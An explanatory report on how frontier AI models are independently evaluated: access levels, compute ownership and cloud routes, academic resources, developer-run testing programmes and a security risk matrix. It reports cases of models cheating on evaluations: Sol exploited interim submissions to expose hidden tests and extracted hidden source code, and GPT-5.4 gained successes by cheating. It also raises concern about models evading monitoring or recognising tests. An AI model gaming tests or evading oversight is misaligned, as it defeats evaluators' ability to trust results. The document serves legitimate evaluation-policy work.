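# Who Controls AI Computing Power and Model Access, and Who Can Independently Evaluate Frontier AI

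## What an outside evaluation needs

An outside evaluation of an AI model is a test by people who do not work for its developer, the company that trains the model and decides how to release it. Governments, customers and researchers use such tests to judge what the model can do and whether the developer's account of its safety is accurate. An independent evaluator is a person or body that tests the model and that the developer neither owns nor governs. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) also calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer and no reward that depends on the findings.

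Most of the debate concerns frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best in performance. Running a model takes its weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model, and compute, which is processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives outsiders access through an API, an interface that sends their inputs to a model on someone else's machines and returns the outputs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

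### One evaluation from start to finish

METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and listed what OpenAI supplied for the test.

An outside evaluation first needs tasks. METR used its own suite of software tasks and aimed to estimate a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Writing tasks takes experts and staff time, which the evaluator can provide without anyone's permission, but it can still run short of tasks that are hard enough. In the same month, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so. Tasks also lose their value if a model has been trained on them, which is one reason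 to keep them private. Privacy is hard to maintain when every question goes to the developer's servers, so *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions guarantees that the developer will not log the tests.

An outside evaluator also needs a harness, the software around the model in a test, including its tools, memory, time limits and token budget. (Tokens are the units of text, each roughly a short word or part of one, by which developers measure and price model use.) METR ran Sol in its own harness, and OpenAI sent a setup guide for Codex, OpenAI's harness. Evaluators can hire engineers to build a harness, but the developer holds much of the knowledge about which prompts and settings bring out a model's full ability. Evaluators call the search for those settings elicitation. Tuning settings on the same questions that produce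 the final score inflates that score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, suggests as a starting point using two to five questions for exploring and 70–80% for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the final run.

The evaluator needs the developer's consent for the third step, running the tasks on the model. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint (a checkpoint is a version of a model saved at one point in its training) and to what METR calls a "railfree" version. This kind of version, also called safeguards-off or helpful-only, has reduced refusals and filters so that the tester can measure what the model can do. METR could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, which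 developers often hide from ordinary users. The model ran on machines OpenAI controlled, so OpenAI supplied compute and permission together and could have withheld both at once.

This step also takes time. The AI Security Institute estimates that a quick automated round with checks and a report takes one to two weeks, and a deep one with expert attempts to break the safeguards takes several weeks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. The developer sets that window, usually around its launch date. To work within it, the institute writes, reviews and approves its experiments, and even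 a draft of the report, before the model arrives.

The evaluator should set the scoring rule, which in this case determined the result. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it packed exploits into its interim submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. If METR counts such attempts as failures, as it usually does, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Although it had used its own tasks, harness and scoring rule, its main conclusion, that Sol was not significantly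 beyond existing models in software and research work, relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

An evaluator may also need the developer's permission to publish. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says there was an informal understanding that they would review it only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require the evaluator to get written approval before publishing. They define OpenAI's confidential information to include the outputs of its unreleased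 models and whatever the evaluator creates by using them. The definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", so it seems to still cover a version with safeguards turned off after the ordinary version goes on sale.

These terms vary between engagements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely and had negotiated the right to tell readers about the redactions.

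### Depth of access, and which model

Evaluators can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token, or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen data). White-box access is full access to the weights and internal activity. The boundaries are not quite settled. Charnock and colleagues classify access to the raw chain of thought as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box, so METR's access to Sol could be called either. A developer can allow white-box testing while keeping the weights on its own servers, by letting evaluators run the analysis through an API or on its premises.

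Some risks depend on how a company uses and guards its models internally. Even full access to a model won't reveal whether the company's monitoring covers every copy it runs. Embedded assessments address such questions by having outsiders work inside a developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this access as "employee-like". Several developers began hosting such assessments in autumn 2026.

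Testing a released product is much simpler to arrange than testing a checkpoint before release. Anyone with an account and a budget can test a released product, and most outside testing is of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), for example, draws its evidence from models that were already available to the public. Testers sign no special agreement, but they do accept the developer's terms of use, and the developer can close their accounts if their probing breaks those terms. A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects good-faith researchers from such bans and from legal action. A released product's safeguards may also hide what the underlying model can do, query limits may leave too little data for firm statistics, and any harm the test uncovers may already have begun.

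A test before release can change the decision to release, but the evaluator takes on obligations that a small research group might struggle to meet. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. The developer may also keep changing the model during the test, in which case the result describes a slightly different model from the one the public gets. The final checkpoint also comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer's own staff may have used a model internally long before outsiders see it, and that some of the most severe risks may arise in that period.

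Evaluators mostly do not need the developer's permission to test an open-weight model. They can download the weights, which gives them white-box access, and keep their copy whatever the developer later decides. But they need compute and the skill to use it. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, the main safety question was whether a malicious user could fine-tune it into something dangerous. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning experiments itself and asked outsiders to review the methods, reasoning that few organisations beyond the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat them. That is a developer's judgement about who can check its work, so it deserves some caution, but the practical difficulty is real. Self-hosting can also introduce errors. Evaluators who compress the weights to fit fewer chips, or misconfigure the software that formats the prompts, can measure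 a degraded model without noticing. The International Network's guide recommends comparing early results with published scores and investigating large gaps.

### Five ways of holding compute

"Having compute" can mean quite different things, and they differ most in who can take it away.

| Way of holding compute | What the holder can do | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Owning chips | Run, fine-tune and inspect any model whose weights it has, for as long as it likes | No supplier, though the owner still needs power, space and maintenance |
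| Leasing capacity from a cloud company | The same, for the length of the lease | The cloud company, by ending or not renewing the contract |
| Buying model use through an API | Send inputs to a closed or open model and read the outputs, at a price per token | The company that runs the API, by closing the account, changing the limits or retiring the model |
| Receiving credits | Whatever the donor's service offers, free up to a set amount | The donor, by letting the credits lapse |
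| Receiving time on a public machine | Run and study open-weight models, or train small ones, within an approved project | The public body that allocates the time |

Evaluators who use owned, leased or public machines control how a model runs, but they can't run a closed model unless its developer gives them the weights. API access and developer credits let them test a closed model, but the company supplying these is often the company under test. Such credits are common. METR, which is funded by donations, has accepted access and tokens from several of the companies it has assessed. OpenAI offers its outside assessors payment or API credits that never depend on the results, and some decline. These arrangements are in slight tension with the standard in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it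 financially or operationally. Even an evaluator that pays for its own API use still depends on the developer operationally.

The supply chain ends with the hyperscalers, the few companies that own very large data-centre fleets (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Because chips differ in speed, analysts often measure these fleets in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing power.

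### Measuring, checking and reproducing

How much of this an evaluator needs depends on its aim. To measure what a model can do or how it tends to behave, as METR tried to do with Sol, an evaluator may need only a good set of tasks and a suitable version of the model.

Checking a developer's claim is a different job, which Brundage and colleagues call verification. The evaluator must confirm whether a specific statement, such as a figure for training compute, is true, and this requires the evidence behind it, which is mostly internal. METR ran into this limit with Sol. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving, but it could not rule out that later models would learn to evade the monitoring. It wrote that a traditional test before release cannot settle the matter without deep access to internal systems. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026)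 bases its whole design on such claims. The developer states what it believes about its safety, and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify it.

To reproduce a result, a second team needs the original tasks, harness and scoring rule, and a record of the exact model version, the company that served it, the prompts and the settings. That model version must still exist, and the team must have access to it. Even then, small differences will remain. Outputs still vary at "temperature zero", the setting that is supposed to remove chance from a model's answers, partly because of how providers batch requests. To repeat all of METR's work on Sol, a second team would have to ask OpenAI for the railfree version and the raw chain of thought.

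### The views and the disputed questions

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that outsiders should test frontier models, but they disagree about who should control access. Some would let developers choose the testers, because developers know their systems and would bear the consequences of a leak. Others would place evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees. Advocates of a government role want public agencies to do the testing and the law to require access, so that it does not depend on developers' goodwill. A fourth group would rather spend public money on compute and rely on open-weight models, which no company can withdraw. The most modest proposal is a safe harbour for anyone who tests a released model in good faith.

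The choice among them depends largely on four factual questions. Are outside evaluators limited most by money, time or permission? Does deeper access change what they find, or mainly how confident they can be? Can an evaluator stay independent of the company that supplies its access? Can anyone else repeat the results?

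## Who owns AI computing power and who can use it

The companies that train frontier models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly use their parent companies' chips. An outside evaluator may therefore depend on both the company that controls the model and a different company that controls the chips.

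The most detailed public figures on ownership come from the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that the five largest hyperscalers together held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held the most, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's compute was in TPUs, which it designs itself. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total.

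### How Epoch AI estimates ownership

Chip buyers rarely disclose what they bought, so Epoch AI uses each maker's revenue, average prices and occasional disclosures to estimate how many AI chips the maker has sold. It then converts these counts to H100-equivalents, weighting each chip type by its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

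Nvidia's chips are the hardest to divide among owners. The company supplies most of the world's AI compute and has many customers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, which through 2024 attributed about 21% of total data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta and 8% each to Amazon and Google. It then checks these shares against the companies' capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, its Nvidia purchases would have shrunk as a fraction of its investment. That seemed implausible during a building boom, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. It also allows for the discounts that large buyers get, and runs a simulation that varies the uncertain inputs to produce a median and a range.

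Other owners' computing power is easier to estimate. Through 2025, Google rented out its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, but neither company sold them. CoreWeave, a large cloud company that specialises in AI, publishes the size of its fleet. For xAI, the developer that SpaceX has since bought, the group bases its estimate on the capacity of xAI's data centres near Memphis.

These methods leave several gaps. Most of the analysts' figures date from 2024 or early 2025, and few analysts covered Oracle. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI cannot list fully, mainly smaller clouds and national projects. The data are therefore poorest for the suppliers an evaluator might use to avoid the hyperscalers. The ownership shares also leave out chips smuggled into China. A separate estimate puts these at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and 2025, which could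 exceed China's official Nvidia purchases but would not change the overall ranking much.

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed and ignore memory, which matters a great deal for running large models. The totals also include delivered chips that are still in storage or waiting for installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The headline share also varies somewhat. An Epoch AI newsletter gives about two-thirds, up from about 60%, for what seems to be the same comparison.

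Ownership has probably shifted since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, the chip company that makes TPUs with Google, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is two-fifths of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025. Not all of these TPUs go to Google, because Anthropic had ordered $21 billion worth by early 2026. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10–20% of the TPUs produced that year if forecasts held. Anthropic owned almost no computing power in 2025, but it may already have a substantial fleet.

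### Owners and users

The number of chips a company owns is a poor guide to how much compute its AI laboratory has. Google rents some of its chips to other companies and uses others to run search, advertising and other products. Meta uses many of its chips to choose what people see on its social networks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers.

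| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
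| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million that may have been running. This fits Epoch AI's tentative conclusion in May that the five leading developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to recommendation systems, smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems for images, biology and robotics. An evaluator who wants to use some of this compute still has to rent it.

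The five estimates vary in reliability. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this to H100-equivalents using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud bill, gives a similar figure of 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The DeepMind estimate depends much more on judgement. It starts with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes that 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud division, but Epoch AI says its estimates of DeepMind's share of each half are partly guesswork.

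The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a leaked OpenAI memo to investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had reason to make a competitor look small, and the figure is hard to reconcile with spending. At 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic would have had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the gap. The SpaceXAI figure also varies between Epoch AI's own pages, with its documentation giving 635,000.

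### Suppliers that are also investors, resellers and rivals

Frontier developers need very large amounts of compute before their models earn anything. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Few companies can supply capacity on that scale, and most of them also build, sell or fund AI models.

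Google rents chips to Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud. It is also an investor in Anthropic, along with Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia (Fortune, 2026). Yet Google DeepMind competes with Anthropic for customers, and it cannot use the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to rent data centre capacity from another rival, SpaceX. The deal covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google has the world's largest fleet of AI chips, but it also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, starting in October.

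Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier, similarly invests in OpenAI, sells access to its models and develops its own. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to a summary of OpenAI's accounts in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors. The accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron.

A supplier with this many interests could favour its own laboratory when chips run short, or use the next contract to demand better terms for reselling the model. But the supplier also depends on the developer. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, according to its share prospectus, and must pay much of this even if it uses less computing power than planned. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet,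 SpaceXAI and Microsoft account for at least $389.9 billion of the total. A cloud company that damaged Anthropic would put this income at risk, and often the value of its stake in Anthropic.

Those shares may carry little formal power. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes on its cover a class of stock with almost no voting rights, held by "primarily strategic business partners" that it does not name. The cloud companies' influence probably comes more from the leases than from votes. The ownership still matters for evaluators, because one who rents from a cloud company to be independent of the developer may be renting from one of the developer's shareholders, which gains if the model sells well.

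### How a model reaches an evaluator through the cloud

An AI developer leases computing capacity from a cloud company, often for several years, and pays for the full amount even if it uses less. The cloud company runs the data centre, and the developer decides which models to train and serve there.

The developer then sells access to the model through its own API. The model runs on the rented chips, but the evaluator has a contract only with the developer.

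Cloud marketplaces, such as Amazon's Bedrock, also sell access to many models. The cloud company provides the developer's model through its own API and bills the customer itself. Epoch AI describes two ways the companies have divided the money. Anthropic records the whole sale as revenue, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share, reportedly about half of Anthropic's gross margin on such sales. These payments came to about $360 million in 2025, or 8% of Anthropic's revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold its models and did not pay for the compute. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of those sales, so an evaluator who buys access to an OpenAI model from Microsoft is in effect only Microsoft's customer.

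The developer may also have no operational control over the machines behind a marketplace, in which case it cannot move them to research or, presumably, free up capacity for an evaluator who needs more. Marketplaces are a fairly small part of the business. Epoch AI estimates that they used about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025 and that Microsoft's marketplace used the equivalent of at most about 25% of OpenAI's own fleet.

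Each route has its own rules. Contracts differ, but the usual division is this:

| Rule | Developer's own API | Cloud marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | The developer limits requests and tokens for each account | The cloud company sets the limits, often separately for each region |
| Identity checks | The developer decides what a customer must prove | The cloud company checks the account holder, and the developer may ask for more before it opens a particular model |
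| Regional limits | The developer chooses which countries to serve, within export law | The developer's restrictions normally still apply, and the cloud company chooses which data centres offer the model |
| Logging | The developer decides what it keeps and who may read it | The cloud company decides, subject to its agreement with the developer |
| Permitted use | The developer's policy | Both companies' policies |

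Quotas matter most to evaluators who run long tasks many times, because a new account may allow far fewer tokens than the test needs. The evaluator then has to request an increase, and on a marketplace that request goes to a company that may know nothing about the test. Identity checks are usually no problem for an established institute but can delay an individual researcher. They also make it harder to test a model anonymously, which evaluators might want to do to make sure they get the same service as other customers.

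Perhaps the best reason to use a marketplace is that an evaluator can test a closed model without revealing the questions to its developer, provided the cloud company's terms keep customers' prompts from the developer. The cloud company still receives the questions, however, and the four largest hyperscalers all have internal AI divisions that work on large models, according to Epoch AI. For example, an evaluator who tests Claude through Google's cloud keeps the questions from Anthropic but sends them to Google, which develops Gemini.

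A marketplace sells only the released product, so an evaluator who wants a version without safeguards or access to the hidden chain of thought still needs an agreement with the developer. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model on rented chips has to follow only the cloud company's rules. The hyperscalers also host open-weight models behind their own APIs. Evaluators who use these don't have to install anything, but they are again subject to the cloud's quotas and logs.

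Because cloud companies supply so much computing power, some researchers have wanted governments to regulate AI through them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that cloud companies secure the systems they host, keep records for regulators, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. The proposal suits OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power, better than the three of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates that own theirs. Google, for example, would be checking on itself. The proposal was meant to give governments information about developers, and it would not by itself give evaluators access to any model. If it led to stricter identity checks, small evaluators who rent chips would have to pass them too.

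### What universities have

Universities could in principle supply many independent evaluators. The best-known evidence on the computing power available to their AI researchers is an April 2024 survey, reported in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). It circulated for three weeks by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels, and 50 researchers at 35 institutions in several countries responded. About 60% were PhD students. Respondents reported what one person or project could use, rather than their department's total.

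The typical respondent could use four GPUs (the kind of chip Nvidia makes) for days at a time. Some better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common GPUs were the RTX 3090 (a desktop chip), the A6000 (a workstation chip) and the A100 (a data-centre chip one generation older than the H100). Only 10% had access to H100s. Even if the typical respondent's four GPUs were all A100s, they would equal about 1.3 H100s by Epoch AI's conversion.

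Renting did not fill the gap, because 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud compute. Price is part of the reason. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. On shared university machines, one respondent reported waiting two to three days for GPUs, and 41% of respondents could not run a single job across several machines at their institution. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters at three out of five or lower.

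The survey was small and relied on volunteers, so people who feel short of compute may have been more likely to answer. Responses also varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent expected the country's universities to share 10,000 H100s. "Four GPUs for days" was therefore common among respondents but is not a reliable average for academia.

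Researchers can still do useful work at that level. Most respondents used their GPUs to run models, fine-tune them or train small ones, and 57% used them to analyse models, which is close to what an evaluator with white-box access does. Khandelwal and colleagues also tested such equipment and estimated that, with better software settings, four A100s could retrain Pythia-1B, a small open-weight model, in 18 days. Its original developers used 64 GPUs for three days, more than twice as much GPU time.

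Four 80-gigabyte A100s have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. An open-weight model with a trillion weights needs about 1,000 gigabytes for the weights alone if each takes eight bits. A typical respondent could therefore download such a model but could not hold it in GPU memory without compressing it heavily. The survey is less informative about access to closed models, because it asked about GPUs and cloud compute, and a researcher with neither might still have had money for API calls.

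Much has changed since April 2024, but not clearly in universities' favour. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and the price of renting GPUs rose by about 30% in 2026. Public programmes now lend computing time to more academics. But two American computer scientists who surveyed the situation in November 2026 still relied on the 2024 figures for how much compute an individual researcher can use.

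*Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), published by the Computing Community Consortium, an American body that promotes computing research, focuses on differences among universities. At American departments that grant PhDs in computing, median research spending rose by about 50% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025, most of the growth was at the departments that spent the most. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. The National Science Foundation, a major funder, made about 20% fewer new grants in its 2025 financial year, although its budget was steady.

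Shared national machines ought to help poorer universities most, but their use shows a similar pattern. Allen and Taufer report that from 2014 to 2023, researchers at universities in the top American category for research activity made up about 71% of users and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Some of this imbalance is expected, because those universities employ a large share of the people who do this kind of work, and the article does not adjust for that. The figures also end before the newest AI programme began. Allen and Taufer suggest that the imbalance also arises because applying for money and machines takes staff and time, which lecturers with heavy teaching loads and no grants office lack. Extra chips would not fix that.

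## The case for developers deciding who tests their models

A university with more chips would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Developers generally want to keep the power to decide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all invite outsiders to test their models, but each chooses the testers and decides what they receive.

Supporters of this view argue that the company should decide who handles its model partly because it has the most to lose. A company whose model causes harm faces lawsuits, regulatory action and lost customers, while an evaluator who misses a danger or loses a password usually has much less at stake. Liability encourages care, but much of the harm may fall on people who never dealt with the company and have no say in who tests its models.

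Developers also know how to get the best performance from their models. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated hacking exercises when its harness condensed earlier work to keep the relevant details. An evaluator who left this feature out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now sends evaluators guidance on such settings and asks those who measure capability to run at least a baseline in Codex. This is a good reason for developers to share what they know, but a weaker reason to let them choose the testers. Outsiders catch errors too. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating, and excluding those reduced the estimate to about six hours.

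The security argument is stronger. An attacker who cannot break into OpenAI might break into a small evaluator that has the same access. A thief with the weights could run the model indefinitely, and notes on training methods could help a competitor build its own. A version without safeguards might help with an attack that the ordinary version would refuse to discuss. Brundage and colleagues, who want much deeper audits than developers now allow, accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

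The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to its members' internal ones, for use "where appropriate". In a voluntary system, the developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate.

### What the voluntary programmes offer

OpenAI's November 2025 account of its external testing describes three kinds of work. Independent laboratories test models with their own methods. For GPT-5, they covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work, and hacking. Other assessors review OpenAI's own methods. They did this for gpt-oss, and OpenAI published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. Subject experts try a model on problems from their own fields. One panel worked through biological scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice and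 how much an expert.

By default, OpenAI gives testers only versions that are public or ready for release. It gives them more access when it considers this necessary to answer an important safety question. Some testers of GPT-5 received early checkpoints, selected internal results, the hidden chain of thought or versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI offers to pay all its testers, and it reviews and approves what they publish.

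The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how developers had arranged outside testing of their 2025 models. It relied partly on the companies' own survey answers.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Nine named organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes | The AI Security Institute and Apollo Research | Companies and civil society groups that Google does not name |
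| Version tested | Early checkpoints and launch candidates, some without filters or refusals | Snapshots from before release | A preview version with safety filters off, through an API |
| Publication | Testers may publish after OpenAI's review | Testers may publish after Anthropic's review | Google's staff rate the severity of the findings and write internal reports |

The longest continuous access that Google gave any tester was three to five weeks, compared with two to three weeks at OpenAI. But readers of Google's report cannot identify the testers or compare their conclusions with the company's. OpenAI's list of nine organisations is more informative, although it includes Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and main supplier. OpenAI's outside tests also finished only after its staff were using GPT-5 widely.

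These companies have similar secrets to protect, yet they chose different terms. xAI gave unnamed testers a helpful-only version for more than five weeks, while Google only switched off the filters. The models may have posed different risks, but the terms probably also reflect each company's preferences.

OpenAI has since widened its programme. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a September 2026 document that sets out four areas and seven principles for assessment. The document is built on the "safety case", a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. A safety case consists of specific claims that evidence can test, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence holds up, whether its staff followed the conditions they had set, and whether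 its training methods reward deception. It also wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether its safeguards withstand attack.

The new programme covers training and internal use as well as release, so assessors could find a problem months before launch. Developers would get time to fix what assessors find before publication, and could request redactions. But OpenAI still chooses the assessors and expects to give each a different part of the safety case based on expertise, so perhaps none would see all of it. According to 杨's Chinese news report *OpenAI新举措*, Anthropic announced a similar expansion that month and planned to bring in evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture to test its frontier models.

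### The Access–Risk Matrix

The most detailed public account of the security risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The paper draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, some of them from frontier developers. Google supported the project. The paper covers closed models and private evaluators, but not government regulators.

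The paper's Access–Risk Matrix pairs eight types of access with eight risks. Model theft means obtaining a working copy, and capability reconstruction means learning enough about a model's training to build a similar one. Manipulation changes the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger, whereas a jailbreak bypasses an unchanged model's safety training. Three more risks are accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the test ends. The last is weaponisation, the use of a model in a real attack, which the paper treats as a possible outcome of the others.

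A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. "Medium" means the access helps the attack substantially without being the main route, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The table groups the ratings by type of access and leaves out pairs that the paper rates as not applicable.

| Type of access | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Jailbreak | Theft, weaponisation, stolen credentials, continuing access | Reconstruction, accidental exposure |
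| Reading weights and internal activity | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, weaponisation, stolen credentials | |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Manipulation, jailbreak, weaponisation, continuing access | Theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials | |
| Configuration, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model | | Jailbreak, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, continuing access | Manipulation |
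| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, stolen credentials | Jailbreak |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak, stolen credentials | Manipulation, weaponisation |
| Tools and outside connections | Continuing access | Jailbreak | |
| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, continuing access | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, jailbreak |

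Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when evaluators can read a model's weights and medium when they can only query it. An evaluator might want to read the weights to examine the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises tests. But if the evaluator can copy the weights, so can anyone who has bribed a member of its staff or taken over a laptop, and the copy would work as well as the original. The researchers expect such thieves to be states or competitors. An attacker limited to queries would have to train an imitation on the model's answers, a process called distillation, which is slower and gives an imperfect copy.

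The paper recommends that the developer guard against theft by keeping the weights in an environment from which nobody can export them. The developer and the evaluator would together limit access to what the test needs, screen the staff involved, and log and review their sessions. A contract would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the evaluator to destroy its data afterwards.

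Some of these controls make evaluation harder. A developer that reviews the session logs may see test questions the evaluator wants to keep private, and staff screening could let it veto individual researchers. Other controls in the paper involve the same trade-off. The paper suggests that evaluators pass a security assessment before they get any access, which is sensible but would favour large organisations. It also suggests that they report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours. For jailbreaks, it proposes short testing windows, which also leave evaluators less time to find anything.

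The ratings are a useful checklist, but they don't show how likely an attack is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. The matrix also doesn't rate the risk that remains once the controls are in place. A developer would need that rating to decide whether to admit an evaluator.

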